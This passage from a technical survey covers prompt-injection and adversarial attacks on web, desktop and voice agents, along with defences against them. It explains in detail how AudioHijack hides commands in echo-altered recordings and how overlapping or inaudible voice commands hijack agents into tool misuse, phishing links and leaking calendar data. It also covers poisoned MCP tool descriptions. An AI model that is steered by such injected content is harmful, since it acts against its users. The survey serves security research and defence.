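The example comes from tests on an outside benchmark, *WASP*. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built it to test web agents more realistically than earlier work, which had often given the attacker too much power or looked at single steps in isolation. The attacker can post text on copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, but does not control the sites, know the model's weights or optimise a loss function. An attack succeeds end to end if it achieves the attacker's goal, such as getting the key added to the project.

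Zingrillo and colleagues tested 19 attacks that required an unauthorised request. With host limits alone, COBRA blocked the five that contacted another site, but all 14 that stayed on the same site succeeded. With site maps, none of the 19 succeeded, and the agent still completed every harmless task. WASP has two more attacks, which COBRA cannot block this way because the harm is in the wording of a permitted message.

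The 73.7 percent is best understood as the share of forbidden requests that host limits let through, and it is weak evidence of how often agents fall for the attacks. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran WASP on ordinary agents built on three recent models. Depending on the model, site and tools, the injections diverted the agent in up to 52.8 percent of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 5.6 percent. As in VPI-Bench, some agents may have failed to finish an attack only because they weren't capable enough.

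### STEER-Bench

WASP's attackers try to add new actions. Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to test attacks that misuse a plan's existing branches. It has 101 tasks in areas such as bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to drug doses. The attacker controls content such as reviews, messages, advertisements or attachments, and sometimes the tools that an outside server offers. The attacker knows how COBRA works but cannot see or change the plan. An attack succeeds if the simulated environment records the harm defined for that task, such as a shipment to the wrong address.

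Some tasks have several attacks, so there are 199 attack cases, in nine groups. The researchers ran each case with all of COBRA's protections and again with the relevant protection switched off. They also ran 74 of the cases on CaMeL-NOVA and on an ordinary agent that chooses each action after looking. The other cases use features that those two agents lack.

| What the attack tries | Cases | Full COBRA | Relevant protection off | CaMeL-NOVA | Ordinary agent |
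|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a value in a permitted request | 26 | 0% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Redirect a request | 24 | 0% | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| Misuse a tool | 15 | 0% | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Switch between web requests and tools | 72 | 0% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Supply a value from an untrusted source | 33 | 0% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Change an approved site or tool description | 5 | 0% | 80% | Not tested | Not tested |
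| Add an action outside the plan | 9 | 0% | 67% | 89% | 89% |
| Use a permission after its branch ends | 10 | 0% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Exploit deeply nested branches | 5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

No attack succeeded against the full system in the 199 cases. On the shared cases, 67 of 74 attacks (90.5 percent) succeeded against the ordinary agent and 65 of 74 (87.8 percent) succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA. A plan that the attacker cannot rewrite therefore barely helped against these attacks, though CaMeL-NOVA ran without data-flow policies.

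With one protection off, 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded overall. These results are more informative than the zeros because they show that most of the attacks would work if COBRA did not check for them.

However, the same researchers built the benchmark and the defence, and several of them had also worked on CaMeL-NOVA. They chose attacks that match COBRA's protections, so any kind of attack they didn't think of would be missing from both the benchmark and the defence. The ordinary agent used UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, so its 90.5 percent is not an estimate for a current commercial agent.

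Attacks meant to add an action outside the plan succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA 89 percent of the time, which is puzzling because its design rules out such actions. This may be because the perception model still chooses where to click, so a false position could cause the same harm without adding a step to the plan. Zingrillo and colleagues do not say whether this happened.

COBRA can also block an attack but leave the user's task unfinished. In 20 of 22 cases where the request lacked a necessary value, it stopped to ask the user. The researchers later simulated the user's answers for 11 such tasks. The agent completed 10 of the 11 harmless versions when the user supplied the missing value, but none when the user told it to use the record on file, even though people would naturally say something like "use my saved address". It stopped safely each time it was told to use the record, and no attack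 succeeded with either answer.

### Does it matter how the model was fooled?

No test of COBRA used an image optimised with gradients. STEER-Bench uses misleading page content and poisoned records, and the outside benchmarks use written instructions or altered tools. The evidence that COBRA protects against perturbed images therefore comes from its design.

The proxy's check on an outgoing request doesn't depend on what the screen shows, so a forbidden request stays forbidden whether the agent clicked because of a fake button, small print or a perturbed photograph. Better attack images would cause more perception errors but would not add operations to the permitted list.

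In one of the two attacks by Foerster and colleagues, a fake cookie notice sends the agent to the attacker's website, so even a host limit would block it. In the other, a perturbed banner makes the agent open a page about a particular drug on the site the user wanted to browse. A host limit would allow that, and a limit by operation would block it only if the map and the plan distinguished that page from the ones the user had asked for.

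The guarantee is weaker when a branch's limits include values reported by the perception model, which COBRA can insert. If the correct price is $40 but the perception model reports $80, a check against the reported price only confirms that the request matches the mistake. A price ceiling from the user's request would not have this problem. COBRA is supposed to take critical values from the user or a source the user has authorised, so its protection depends on the planner identifying which values are critical.

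Foerster and colleagues had expected any data-flow defence for screen agents to be probabilistic, because a click has no fixed meaning. COBRA partly overcomes this limitation by giving a definite answer about each request. However, it does not check whether a branch's condition is true, so an attacker can still choose among outcomes the user has permitted, as a seller does by altering a product photo.

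### Tests that other researchers built

Zingrillo and colleagues also used four published benchmarks. Two cover tools that websites or other services offer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call tools. A malicious server can put instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads before it visits any page.

| Benchmark | Attack cases | Blocked | Not blocked |
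|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, attacks on computer-controlling agents | 51 | 51 | None |
| WASP, with site maps | 21 | 19 | Harmful wording in permitted messages |
| MCPTox, poisoned tool descriptions | 1,223 | 1,210 | Hidden effects inside the tool's server |
| MCPSecBench, other attacks on tools | 17 | 9 | Attacks on parts of the software that COBRA does not cover |
| Total | 1,312 | 1,289 | 23 cases |

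MCPTox supplies 93 percent of the 1,289 cases, and those test tool calls with names and arguments, so the total is weaker evidence for screen agents than its size suggests. COBRA handles such calls well for the same reason that text-based defences do. In the 13 MCPTox cases it missed, the legitimate and harmful calls were identical, and only the server behaved differently.

The OS-Harm cases are closer to attacks on agents that read screens. CaMeL-NOVA also blocked all 51 of these, since the injected actions were not in its plan. To test COBRA's proxy separately, the researchers told an ordinary agent to obey the injected instructions in the 21 cases that led to unauthorised web requests. All 21 attacks worked without the proxy and none worked with it. The other 30 used channels such as email protocols, which the proxy does not inspect, so only the fixed plan blocked them. If an attacker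 could steer a plan that already included an action over one of these channels, COBRA would have no second check.

### Are the limits themselves correct?

Even if a proxy enforces its limits perfectly, the limits themselves can be wrong. For 30 cases from STEER-Bench, Zingrillo and colleagues listed by hand the operations the user had authorised, then tested whether the generated limits allowed those operations and blocked others. The limits were right in 28 cases. In one of the remaining cases they blocked an authorised operation, and in the other they allowed an unauthorised one.

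The second error is the dangerous one because the user would get no warning. It occurred once in 30 cases, which is too small a sample to show how common it is. The true rate could plausibly be well below 1 percent or as high as about 17 percent. The benchmark's attacks are also fixed, so the zero in 199 does not show how COBRA would do against an attacker who looked for mistakes in its limits.

In the benchmark, COBRA wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs because combined limits ruled out a legitimate action. All four were in the two groups that test changes of branch and nested branches.

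### The cost in completed tasks

Zingrillo and colleagues measured usefulness on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-MCP, which lets agents use both the screen and tools. Each agent had up to five attempts per task, and a task counted as complete if any attempt succeeded.

| Models | Ordinary agent | With COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-5 in every role | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 in every role | 42.1% | 25.5% |
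| OpenCUA-32B, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |

The fairest comparison uses the same model with and without COBRA. With COBRA, the number of tasks completed fell by about a quarter for Sonnet-5, from 184 to 140, and by about two fifths for Kimi-K2.5. The small models did better with COBRA, but they also gained a much stronger planner, so their improvement is not evidence that the restrictions help.

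The effect varied by program. In the spreadsheet LibreOffice Calc, Sonnet-5 completed 35 of 47 tasks alone and 14 with COBRA. In the code editor VS Code, it completed 14 of 23 alone and 18 with COBRA. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute the overall drop to the difficulty of planning without seeing the screen. The small number of wrongly blocked runs in STEER-Bench supports this explanation.

As with CaMeL-NOVA, a success rate that allows five attempts overstates how well the system would perform on real accounts. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, COBRA completed 78 of the 361 tasks (21.6 percent) on the first attempt and 133 within five. When the researchers had the planner write five plans and merge them into one program with more fallbacks, first-attempt successes rose to 105 (29.1 percent). This cost $0.59 per task, compared with $0.33 for standard planning, including its retries.

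All these runs used only host limits, so the results do not reflect any drop in task completion from finer checks. In a small test with site maps, COBRA completed 10 of 11 website tasks that it had completed with host limits.

### When the request does not show the harm

Some requests omit the information needed to tell whether they are harmful. A shop's checkout message, for example, may contain the product numbers but no price. COBRA then has to read the price from the screen, where the perception model may confuse it with a number in an advertisement or a review. In the electricity example, the proxy could not enforce the $100 limit if the payment request identified the bill but not the amount.

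ceLLMate offers a partial solution for web pages. Amazon's order request does not reliably supply the total, so the site map gives the location of the total in the page's code, and ordinary software reads it there. The software has to make sure that the total is up to date, since the agent may have just changed a quantity. This approach still requires someone to maintain the map, and it does nothing for a desktop program without such code.

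An agent with a $50 limit per order could also get around it by placing two orders of $49. ceLLMate can count requests and permit only one, but COBRA's request checks do not enforce a count. COBRA's plan may also repeat a payment by accident if a tool makes the payment but the confirmation gets lost, because the plan's fallback may try again through the screen. The COBRA paper does not test this case.

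Free text is harder to limit. A request to post a comment looks the same whether the comment is polite, abusive or full of private information. A plan could require the exact words if the user has dictated them, but if the user has only asked for a helpful reply, no simple rule can check whether the agent's reply is what the user wanted.

Programs outside the browser may use other channels. An email program may send messages through its own protocol, and an editor may write straight to a file. Some websites also use persistent connections called WebSockets, whose messages ceLLMate does not interpret.

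Controls in the operating system could close part of this gap. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for agents that write software, intercepts the calls that programs make to the operating system. It blocks direct outside connections and sends all network traffic through a proxy, which checks the address, method and content of each web request. That would stop an email program from bypassing the proxy, but might also stop it from sending legitimate mail. The system would still need a way to check whether a permitted program was changing the right file for the right reason.

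### Sites that publish no map

Few websites publish such a map. Without one, COBRA falls back on host limits, which let through all 14 same-site attacks in the WASP test. Site owners know their own operations best, but they may not want to help agents, especially if they earn money from showing ads to human visitors.

Zingrillo and colleagues therefore built a tool that explores a site and drafts a map. Its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks in OSWorld-MCP and 18 of 26 tasks on the Reddit-like forum. Someone still has to review each draft, and the user has to approve the finished map, including its descriptions of what the operations do, though few users could spot a misleading description.

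Other defences need similar work in advance. Chow and colleagues defined a list of named operations by hand for each site, and their agent, Baya, writes its whole program from that list instead of clicking. Baya completed 77.8 percent of tasks, averaged over three models and four sites, compared with 55.1 percent for an ordinary browser agent and 66.7 percent for one that could also use the named operations. No WASP attack succeeded against Baya. It took about 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task, compared with 60 seconds and $0.16 for the ordinary browser agent.

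Baya also gives an altered image few chances to fool a model. Only 11 of 627 programs passed any website content to a model while they ran, because ordinary code did the sorting, filtering and matching. Baya's guarantee does not cover attacks that change the result of an authorised task, such as which product the agent buys.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent see the page but covers the parts that strangers can write or upload, including images. The agent can ask a separate model about a covered part, but normally gets back only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. An attacker can still make that model give a false answer and steer the agent to the wrong item. The method also needs labels for untrusted areas. When a language model produced them from the page's structure alone,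 it missed 8.5 percent of the groups of page elements on GitLab and 5.8 percent on Booking.com. A related system, *Prismata* (2026), restricts what an agent may read and do on each part of a page, but handles only text.

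## Altered recordings that hijack voice agents: AudioHijack

A stranger's content can reach an agent through audio as well as through a screen. When a user asks a voice agent to transcribe a meeting or name a song, someone else usually made the recording and may have altered it.

Attacks on speech recognition software are older than voice agents. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main stages. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and other researchers described hidden voice commands, which are distorted sounds that speech recognisers could still act on. In 2018 Carlini and David Wagner altered recordings so that a recogniser produced a transcript chosen by the attacker. Later researchers hid such changes under louder sounds or designed them to survive playback in a room. Once audio-language models could respond to speech directly, many researchers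 turned to jailbreaks. Some read known text jailbreaks aloud, and others edited or perturbed the spoken request.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) sorts audio jailbreaks by whether they change the words, the acoustics, the signal or the model's internal representation of the sound. WhisperInject, from *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), changes the signal. The attacker has the model's weights and starts with a harmless spoken message. The first stage uses a reward-guided search to find a harmful answer that the model itself can be led to write. The second stage perturbs the message until the model gives that answer, while people still recognise the original words. Across five models, the average success rate was 46 to 75 percent on one set of harmful requests and 71 to 81 percent on another, depending on which of three methods judged the answers.

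### When the attacker is not the user

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AudioHijack, a prompt injection attack hidden in a recording that the user will give to the agent. The attacker has the model's weights and can alter the recording, but cannot see or change what the user says or types. The recording also has to sound ordinary, because the user may listen to it. A jailbreaker has neither constraint, since they choose everything the model hears and don't need to hide the attack from anyone.

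Such a recording could be an online video or the attacker's own voice in a meeting that an assistant is following. Some agents, such as OpenClaw, can also fetch media from messages and web pages without the user choosing a file. Chen and colleagues found only one earlier study of this threat, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2023. That study covered two models and placed no limit on how audible the changes were.

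Chen and colleagues choose a reply in advance and search for a change to the recording that makes the model write that reply. Mixing a spoken instruction into the recording is a more obvious method, but the user might hear the instruction, and some models answer questions about sounds without following spoken instructions. The chosen reply can itself contain an instruction. If a model has just written that it will email the user's calendar to some address, it is likely to call the email tool next.

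This method needs a model that takes in sound directly. Against a chained pipeline, the attacker would have to make the speech recogniser transcribe the recording as the instruction, as Carlini and Wagner did.

### Finding a gradient through sound tokens

Like the image attacks, AudioHijack uses the gradient of a loss with respect to the input. The attacker can compute this gradient in the usual way for nine of the 13 models in the study. The other four convert sound into discrete tokens, which interrupts the calculation.

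The tokeniser in such a model has a codebook, a fixed list of vectors $c_1, c_2, \dots$. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector $e_t$, and the tokeniser replaces it with the number of the nearest codebook entry:

$$z_t = \arg\min_k \|e_t - c_k\|$$

A slight change to the sound usually leaves the nearest entry, and so the token, the same, which means the gradient gives the attacker no direction. Occasionally the change makes another entry the nearest, and the token changes abruptly. Aichberger and colleagues had a similar problem with the screen parser, but they only needed its output to stay fixed, whereas an attacker who works through a tokeniser needs the tokens to change.

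Chen and colleagues solve this by replacing the choice of one entry with a set of weights when they compute the gradient. In standard notation, the weight of entry $k$ is

$$w_{t,k} = \frac{\exp\left((-\|e_t - c_k\| + g_k)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((-\|e_t - c_j\| + g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Nearer entries get larger weights. The random numbers $g_k$ let the search sample different plausible tokens, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread.

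Suppose there are only two entries, at distances 1.0 and 1.2 from the sound's vector. With no randomness and $\tau = 1$, the nearer one has a weight of 0.550. A small change to the sound makes the distances 1.05 and 1.15. The nearer entry is still the chosen token, but its weight has fallen to 0.525, so the attacker can tell that the change is moving the sound toward the other token. To see what the model will write, the attacker still runs it as in normal use, with a single token chosen at each point.

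### One recording for many requests

A recording that hijacks a model when the user asks for a transcript may fail when the user asks who is speaking. Chen and colleagues examined the model's attention weights and found that when an attack failed on a new request, the request had drawn attention away from the recording.

To address this, AudioHijack optimises one recording against many requests at once, as Aichberger and colleagues did with their universal patches, so that the search cannot depend on the wording of any one request. The search also favours recordings that draw the model's attention, while still requiring a particular reply. PRAC does something similar with product photos but does not specify an answer.

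Chen and colleagues tested the two methods separately on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral. Recordings made for a single pair of requests produced the intended behaviour on new requests 18 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Recordings made for many requests did so more than 77 percent of the time in every case. The attention term raised the success rate by 11 to 33 percentage points for the first group but only 1 to 14 for the second, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on many requests.

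### Hiding the change as echo

In a room, a listener hears a sound along with faint, delayed copies that bounce off the walls. A program can add such copies to a recording $x$ by convolution:

$$(x * h)[n] = \sum_j h[j]\, x[n-j]$$

Here $n$ is a moment in the recording, and $h[j]$ is the strength of the copy that arrives $j$ samples late. AudioHijack starts with the echo of a real room, $h_0$. It then adjusts the echo separately for each stretch of the recording, about a fifth of a second long, smooths the joins and restores the original loudness.

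Ordinary added noise is independent of the recording, so it can be heard in the pauses, and it often sounds like electronic hiss. An echo is made from the recording itself, so it is strongest where the recording is loud and fades soon after the sound stops. People are also used to some echo in recordings, so a user who has never heard the original has little reason to be suspicious.

The complete objective combines the three aims:

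$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{pen}} + \beta L_{\text{att}}$$

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[L\big(M(\hat{x}, c),\, y\big)\right], \quad L_{\text{pen}} = \|\hat{x} - x * h_0\|_2, \quad L_{\text{att}} = \max(\kappa - W, 0)$$

- $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the model $M$ becomes more likely to write the attacker's reply $y$ when it receives the altered recording $\hat{x}$. The average is over the training requests $c$.
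- $L_{\text{pen}}$ keeps the altered recording close to the original as it would sound with a natural echo. It is a penalty, so there is no fixed perturbation budget.
- $L_{\text{att}}$ applies when $W$, the average attention on the recording, is below a chosen floor $\kappa$. Above the floor it is zero, and the search gains nothing from drawing more attention.

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the penalty and the attention term count.

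### Does it sound like the original?

Chen and colleagues measured how much each method distorted 15 recordings of speech, other sounds and music. One measure was the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the recording's power with that of the change. For speech, the ratio was 9.9 decibels for added noise with a fixed cap, 22.2 decibels for added noise with a penalty, and 29.3 decibels for echo. At 29.3 decibels, the recording has roughly 850 times the power of the change, compared with about 160 times at 22.2 decibels.

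The echo version scored 3.16 on PESQ, a standard estimate of perceived speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5. The noise versions scored 1.18 and 2.23. Music hid the changes best, as measured by signal-to-noise ratio, probably because it often has some echo already.

These figures make the echo method look a little better than it is. Chen and colleagues compared the echo versions with a copy of the original that had a natural echo added, because they considered this fairer. The scores therefore leave out the effect of the natural echo, which someone who knew the original might notice. The study describes the changes as imperceptible, but it had no human listeners, and its evidence is that software rates the changes as close to ordinary echo.

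### Results on 13 models

The 13 open audio-language models have 2 to 9 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tried to induce six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing a harmless request, stating something false, giving the user a phishing link, taking on a strange persona, and misusing a tool.

For every kind of attack except tool misuse, the researchers chose two target replies and made one 15-second recording for each combination of reply and model. They optimised each recording with 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others, some typed and some spoken. The 13,000 trials therefore used only 130 altered recordings, so the results are stronger evidence that an altered recording works with many requests than that an attacker can make any recording work.

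AudioHijack was scored on whether the output contained the exact target reply and on whether the model showed the intended behaviour, as judged by three language models. Averaged over the attacked models, the exact reply appeared in 89 to 95 percent of trials, depending on the kind of misbehaviour, and the intended behaviour in 84 to 94 percent. The gap between the two measures was wider for false statements on VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, which sometimes wrote the false claim and then corrected it.

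The paper's headline range of 79 to 96 percent covers all six kinds of misbehaviour, but both the lowest and highest figures are for tool misuse, which Chen and colleagues could test on only three models.

SpeechGPT was much harder to hijack than the other models. The exact reply appeared in 23 to 57 percent of trials and the intended behaviour in 15 to 42 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SpeechGPT's vocabulary of only 1,000 sound tokens. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which also use discrete tokens, have more than 16,300 each. With a small vocabulary, many slightly different sounds become the same token, so the attacker has fewer distinct inputs to choose from.

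This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too, and the researchers did not test the same model with different vocabularies. Even if it is right, using a coarse vocabulary as a defence may stop a model from picking up the tone and background sounds that make direct audio input useful, because the model could no longer register small differences in sound.

The attack's success also depends on the length of the recording. On Voxtral-Mini, the attack succeeded at least 75 percent of the time for every kind of misbehaviour with a 10-second recording, and at least 63 percent with a 7.5-second one. Long recordings are harder to attack if the attacker can alter only part of them. In 97 percent of trials on Gemma-3n, the smallest model, altering a 15-second passage of a one-minute recording made the model reply that it heard nothing. With a ten-minute recording, this fell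 to 58 percent, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89 percent.

Preparing the attack on the one-minute recording took 32 minutes on two graphics processors, and the ten-minute one took 107 minutes. Meng Chen, the lead author, gave IEEE Spectrum a similar figure of half an hour, according to Futurism's *The Quiet Place*. The attacker can then use the recording repeatedly against the same model.

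### From a hijacked reply to a tool call

Three of the models, Ultravox-v5, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, can call tools. Chen and colleagues gave them tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar events and sending email. An attack succeeded if the model called the right tool, in valid syntax, with the attacker's arguments. The success rate is therefore a product of three proportions:

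$$\text{success} = P(\text{tool called}) \times P(\text{valid syntax}) \times P(\text{correct execution})$$

Each proportion includes only the trials that passed the previous step. Some target replies were the tool call itself, while others were sentences announcing the action, after which the model had to write the call.

| Unauthorised action | Target reply | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
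|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Tool call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Search the web | Sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | Tool call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Download a file | Sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| List the calendar, then email it | Sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

In the download attacks, all three models were easier to hijack with a complete tool call. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because developers have trained these models too heavily on structured output. A simpler explanation is that a complete call leaves the model less to get right. Aichberger and colleagues put a whole program into their image patches for that reason.

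The calendar attack needs two steps instead of one complete call, because the email's contents depend on what the calendar tool returns. Most of Voxtral-Mini's failures occurred because it stopped before the second step to ask the user for confirmation. This pause came from the model's own behavior rather than from separate software, so an attacker could try to train it away.

### Commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral

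Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three commercial models through their providers' interfaces: a version of Phi-4-Multimodal hosted on Microsoft's Azure, and Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small, both hosted by Mistral. They used local copies of the first two models to make the recordings. For Voxtral-Small, they used recordings made on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model, with 3 billion parameters instead of 24 billion.

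| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal on Azure | Voxtral-Mini | Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two columns show attacks on services whose models closely match ones the attacker can download, so they provide little evidence about attacks on a provider that keeps its model secret. The researchers used the same tool definitions as in their local tests but did not know how the services presented tools to the model, so the match was not perfect.

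These rates also cover only trials that had already succeeded on the local model. The researchers sent 50 such trials for each kind of misbehaviour, so the 58 percent figure for tool misuse is not directly comparable with the local results. A real attacker could also discard recordings that fail in local tests, but could not choose the user's request.

Of the models in the study, Voxtral-Small is the closest to an unfamiliar target, and its results partly fit the pattern from image attacks. False refusals, which can take many forms, transferred in 65 percent of trials, while phishing links, which have to be exact, transferred in 14 percent. Tool misuse fits less well, because 41 percent of those attacks worked even though a call's arguments also have to be exact. Some of the target replies let the receiving model write the call itself, which may have helped.

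Chen and colleagues acknowledge that recordings made to attack one model do not work well enough on others, especially those from different families. They reported the attacks to Microsoft and Mistral.

### Defences tested on altered recordings

The simplest defence was a warning in the prompt, with examples of a normal reply and a hijacked one. On Voxtral-Mini, it lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for every kind of misbehaviour except refusals and phishing links.

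In another defence, the model checked whether its reply matched the user's request. This caught 28 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4 percent of normal replies. It missed almost all the false refusals and false claims that the audio was silent, since a model may give the same replies when there is no attack.

The researchers also tried to detect altered recordings. One method hid some of the audio tokens from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. Given a random altered recording and a random clean one, it ranked the altered one as more suspicious 71 to 85 percent of the time. When the threshold was set to make the miss rate and the false alarm rate equal, both were between 21 and 36 percent. Comparing the model's predictions before and after resampling, filtering or other distortions did little better than guessing.

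The best detector measured the attention shift that the attack creates. For each reply, it subtracted the attention on the user's request from the attention on the recording in every part of the model, and a simple classifier used these differences to tell hijacked replies from normal ones. The detector found 93 percent of the attacks, and 98 percent of its alarms were correct.

The second figure would be lower in practice because altered recordings are rare. Assuming the test had equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.9 percent of the clean ones. In a million recordings, a thousand of them altered, it would then correctly flag about 930 and wrongly flag about 19,000.

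Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about this detector and lowered the attention floor $\kappa$ to make the shift smaller. The detector then caught 69 percent of the attacks, and 90 percent of its alarms were correct, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. This was a mild adaptation, since the attacker did not optimise against the detector's score.

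Other researchers have tried to clean the sound before it reaches the model. Wang and colleagues describe systems that reconstruct a recording with a generative model, but researchers have tested these mostly on speech recognition and speaker verification. Reconstruction may also remove details that an audio-language model needs. ERASE, a training defence, needs a separate passage to blank out, but AudioHijack's echo runs through the same sound the user wants processed.

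### Through a loudspeaker

Chen and colleagues fed their altered recordings to the models as digital files. They report no test with a loudspeaker and leave real devices to future work, although Wang and colleagues list AudioHijack among attacks that work over the air.

The attack is much harder when the recording is played aloud, because the speaker, the room and the microphone all change the sound, and the room adds its own echo to the one the attacker designed. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) notes that people can typically hear attacks that still work after these changes.

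There is evidence that other attacks can still work after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), researchers altered 100 spoken sentences to attack speech recognition, played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The recogniser's word error rate was 78.23 percent, compared with 7.45 percent for unaltered sentences played and recorded the same way. However, ruining a transcript is easier than making a model write a chosen command.

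Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tried the harder task on Qwen2-Audio, an open model. Their attacker has the model's weights and plays a four-second noise near the victim's device. The noise is a sound of its own and does not have to resemble an existing recording. In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, A(x))\right)\right]$$

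Here $x$ is the noise, $\epsilon$ limits its amplitude, and $y$ is the text the model should write. $A$ stands for random distortions that imitate playback, such as a shift in time, background noise or missing frequencies.

The researchers played the noise from a laptop, recorded it on a phone and gave the recording to the model. They counted a success when the output contained the target text:

| Distortions used in training | Success after playback |
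|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and background noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and missing frequencies | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Each figure is based on only ten sampled outputs, and the model received the noise without any user speech. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote certain words, such as its own wake phrase. No tool was connected, so the experiment does not show that the noise could make the model change a calendar or send money.

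This attack failed every time the researchers changed the recording's sample rate by 20 percent or passed it through EnCodec, a neural audio compressor. Removing background noise stopped it only at full strength. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker could include these steps when training the attack, and Wang and colleagues cite attacks on audio-language models that already survive lossy compression.

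A noise played through the air also has to work despite the other sounds the microphone picks up. An attacker close enough to play one could use ordinary speech instead, and *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tests malicious instructions that overlap with the user's voice.

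## Attackers who speak over the user, and access limits for voice agents

A phone's microphone picks up everyone in the room. If someone plays a command while the user is talking, the agent receives both voices in one recording and may follow that command instead of the user's. *Piggybacking on Perception*, published in July 2026, tests how often this happens.

The attacker can play sound near the user's device but knows nothing about the model's weights, standing instructions or tools. The attack does not minimise a loss function. The attacker prepares a spoken command and adjusts its volume and length to fit the moment when the agent is listening. In simplified form, the agent then hears

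$$y(t) = x_{\text{user}}(t) + \lambda\, x_{\text{attack}}(t)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the loudness of the attack. Each command opens with a short phrase that makes it sound like the next step in the task. Depending on the phrase, the average success rate ranged from about 20 to 61 percent.

The user also has to miss the command, or at least fail to understand it. The researchers tested ten attack patterns in three families:

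- Inaudible attacks carry the command on sound too high for people to hear. Imperfections in the microphone turn it back into something the agent can interpret, as other researchers showed on older voice assistants in 2017.
- Barely intelligible attacks distort the command until people take it for noise.
- Attacks that confuse by meaning use speech that people hear but may not follow, such as very fast speech, a dialect or a foreign language.

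### The AudioAgentSecurity benchmark

The researchers wrote 200 pairs of instructions, one from the user and one from the attacker, in eight settings: smart homes, finance, media, software development, privacy, navigation, office work and system control. In one finance example, the user asks the agent to pay the water bill, and the attacker wants it to approve all future transfers. The researchers generated both voices with a speech synthesiser and mixed them into one audio file.

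Eleven models received the files and more than 50 simulated tools. An attack counted as successful if the model's response and tool calls followed the attacker's command. Another language model helped judge this. The table averages the results over the eleven models. It also shows the attack success rate with CADV, the researchers' own defence, and what volunteers noticed in a separate test with a phone.

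| Family | Patterns | Success, mixed files | Range between patterns | Success with CADV | What volunteers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | 2 | 76.1% | 71–82% | 18.1% | Little |
| Barely intelligible | 5 | 34.2% | 6–76% | 7.0% | Often an odd sound |
| Confusing in meaning | 3 | 57.0% | 42–72% | 22.7% | A voice, but seldom its meaning |

The hijacking rate was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.1 percent, and lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 27 percent. GPT-4o's audio model was in between, at 49.6 percent. Newer voice models have since come out, so these rates are for an older generation.

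Flash-Lite's low attack success rate is weak evidence of security, because the model carried out only 42 percent of users' instructions even without an attack. The researchers suggest a "capability paradox", in which models that are better at understanding speech are also easier to hijack, but their results fit this only loosely. Qwen3-Omni-Flash carried out 93.5 percent of ordinary instructions, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, yet attacks on it succeeded a below-average 45.1 percent of the time.

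A hijacked agent may also do what the user asked, which leaves the user little reason to check what else it did. With one inaudible pattern, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 86.5 percent of trials and completed the user's task in 51 percent, so it must have done both in at least 37.5 percent.

### What the researchers tested in real rooms

The main results come from mixed audio files, so they leave out the effects of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. This matters most for the inaudible attacks, which depend on how a particular microphone distorts ultrasound.

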